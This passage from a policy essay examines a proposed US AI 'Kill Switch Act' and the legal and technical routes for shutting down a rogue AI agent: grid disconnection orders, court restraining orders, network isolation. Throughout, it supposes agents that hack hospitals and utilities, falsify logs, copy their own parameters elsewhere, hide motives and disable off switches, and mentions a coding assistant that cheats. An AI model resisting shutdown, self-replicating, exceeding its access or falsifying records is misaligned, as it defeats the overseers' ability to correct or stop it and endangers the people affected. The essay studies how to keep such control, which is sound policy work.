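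The department could argue that its authority to direct deliveries includes the authority to withhold them, but that would be a new use of the law. It issued 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, all in response to short-term crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat. It has issued 61 in the last two years, some of them to keep power stations open past their planned retirement. A federal appeals court recently rejected the department's reading of "emergency" and cancelled an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant running. That ruling would give government lawyers reason to be cautious about interpreting the section even more broadly.

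The department has wanted data centres to keep running even when it wanted them off the grid. During the heatwave of July 2026, it told those on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Section 215A of the same Act, which Congress added in 2015, might fit some AI emergencies better. If the President declares in writing that a cyberattack or physical attack threatens the grid, the Energy Secretary can order emergency measures to protect it. The orders can apply to the owners, operators and users of critical electrical equipment, and they last up to 15 days unless the Secretary renews them. If the agent in the Brown example had entered the utilities' control systems, the Secretary could perhaps order its site disconnected to protect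 the grid, but not if the agent had attacked only hospitals. Lawyers might also argue over whether software that nobody instructed to attack had committed the "malicious act" the section requires.

States have more authority over a site's supply but designed it for other purposes. Federal regulators left retail rates, terms and conditions to the states when they told grid operators in June 2026 to connect large users faster, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Regulators Order Grid Operators to Speed Power* (2026). State rules generally let a utility disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, tampers with a meter or has dangerous wiring, often after a warning. The usual grounds don't include running a dangerous program. Texas requires equipment for disconnecting some new data centres, but only for use in power shortages. A governor's emergency powers might go further, although they vary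 between states and a company could challenge their use against a computer program.

The grid operator PJM proposed a procedure for moving data centres onto backup generators in a shortage, but said it had no authority of its own to curtail their power, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot.

Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if private companies won't act. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side first if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. A hospital that the agent had hacked or the Justice Department could ask for one under the federal computer-crime law. In April 2011 the department obtained such an order against Coreflood, a network of infected computers that stole financial information. The court let the government replace the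 servers that controlled the network and send the infected machines a command to stop.

A data-centre operator could turn off the firm's racks within minutes of receiving a court order. Collecting enough evidence to persuade a judge would take longer, particularly if the agent had falsified the logs. A warrant to seize the servers as evidence of a crime might be quicker still, since a judge can approve one by telephone, but police would then have to enter the building and find the right racks. Both routes seem workable against an agent that doesn't know about them, and courts can keep the application secret until someone carries out the order.

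Officials might also act first and defend themselves later. Section 202(c) protects anyone who obeys an order under it, even if a court later cancels that order, so a utility would have little reason to refuse a legally doubtful one. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used powers designed for war and sudden emergencies to keep ageing coal plants open, enlarging the President's role and reducing that of the independent regulator. An administration willing to do that might also order a disconnection. The Brown finding is therefore best understood as a claim about how quickly officials could act lawfully. Officials willing to exceed their authority could probably disconnect a site from the grid within hours.

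### Whether the cut works, and whether copies remain

A lawful grid disconnection might not stop the computers. Dozens of Virginian data centres kept running on backup power when they lost the grid. Colgan and colleagues list backup power among five failure modes for a shutdown order, along with the difficulty of physically locating the agent and legal and institutional uncertainties. They call the grid "at best a weak backstop". The court order should therefore name the breakers or circuits that feed the firm's racks from the batteries, and require the operator to keep them open.

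Cutting the site's network connections would isolate an agent that was still running, but only if every connection were cut. A shared data centre may have links to many carriers, and the agent might have a route that investigators had missed. Section 706 of the Communications Act, the main federal law on closing communications networks, lets the President close wired networks only in a state or threat of war.

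The last premise is probably the weakest for a finished model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before officials detect it and issue an order. In their example, the model's parameters are on the firm's own leased machines, so the agent might be able to reach them. The Kill Switch Act treats a system's unauthorised access to its own parameters as a loss-of-control scenario, so the department could act before the system had copied them anywhere.

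Cutting power does little once copies of an AI system have spread around the world. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread globally. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that the response to the second kind should be to make other systems harder to attack. An order to cut power is suited to the first kind, while the AI system still depends on hardware that people can reach.

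If each of the five premises had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the premises aren't independent, since slow detection, for instance, gives a system more time to make copies. Most of the premises are much more likely to hold for a large training run, whose machines are easy to find and hard to replace, than for a finished model.

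### Objections to the Kill Switch Act

A Secretary could misuse the power to threaten a company that had criticised the President, or to favour its competitor. The bill partly addresses this risk by requiring a proportionate order, consultation and a report to Congress, and by giving the company a right to go to court. The company also keeps control of its own servers. But the Secretary who issued the order also decides the first appeal, and the company has to stay shut down in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. Having them expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge agreed to an extension would limit the damage from an unjustified order.

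The sponsors reply that the government already intervenes without proper rules. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, they say the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. This is a good argument for having some law, since an export rule has no connection to the danger of a model running inside the US, but it doesn't justify leaving an order in force indefinitely.

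Another objection is that the bill could give people a false sense of safety. A company could demonstrate its shutdown command every month and still fail to stop a model that had disabled the command or copied itself. The bill does not require regular drills, unlike the British clause, and its published standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. One supporter, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, the group behind the British amendment, calls the bill "a great step in the right direction" but says the risk from superintelligent AI needs more work. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. On that view, the bill should at least make companies build a control they might otherwise neglect.

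Shutting down a widely used model would also interrupt the businesses and public services that depend on it. Lieu and Moran's bill addresses this through its graduated scale, which includes the option of moving to an earlier version of the model. A hospital whose software had to switch to last year's model, for example, would notice some loss of quality but could keep working. The department must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, which is more than the British clause required. The bill doesn't repeat this duty for emergency orders, though the proportionality requirement probably has a similar effect.

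Some critics also worry that shutdown rules will hold back the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust developers who can stop their systems. That may be true of customers such as banks, but it is less clear that a company racing to release a model would gain from a switch that the government can order it to use.

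Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the wider debate is dangerously unclear about who would trigger a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act gives the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee whom the President can dismiss. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two would add an independent check without delaying the first order. The bill names the model as the target, but not the buildings or machines, so it offers no direct way to shut down a copy that the developer doesn't control. Its list of incidents that can justify action is broad enough to include both a failed shutdown and a coding assistant that cheats, and it lets the Secretary decide how forcefully to respond to each.
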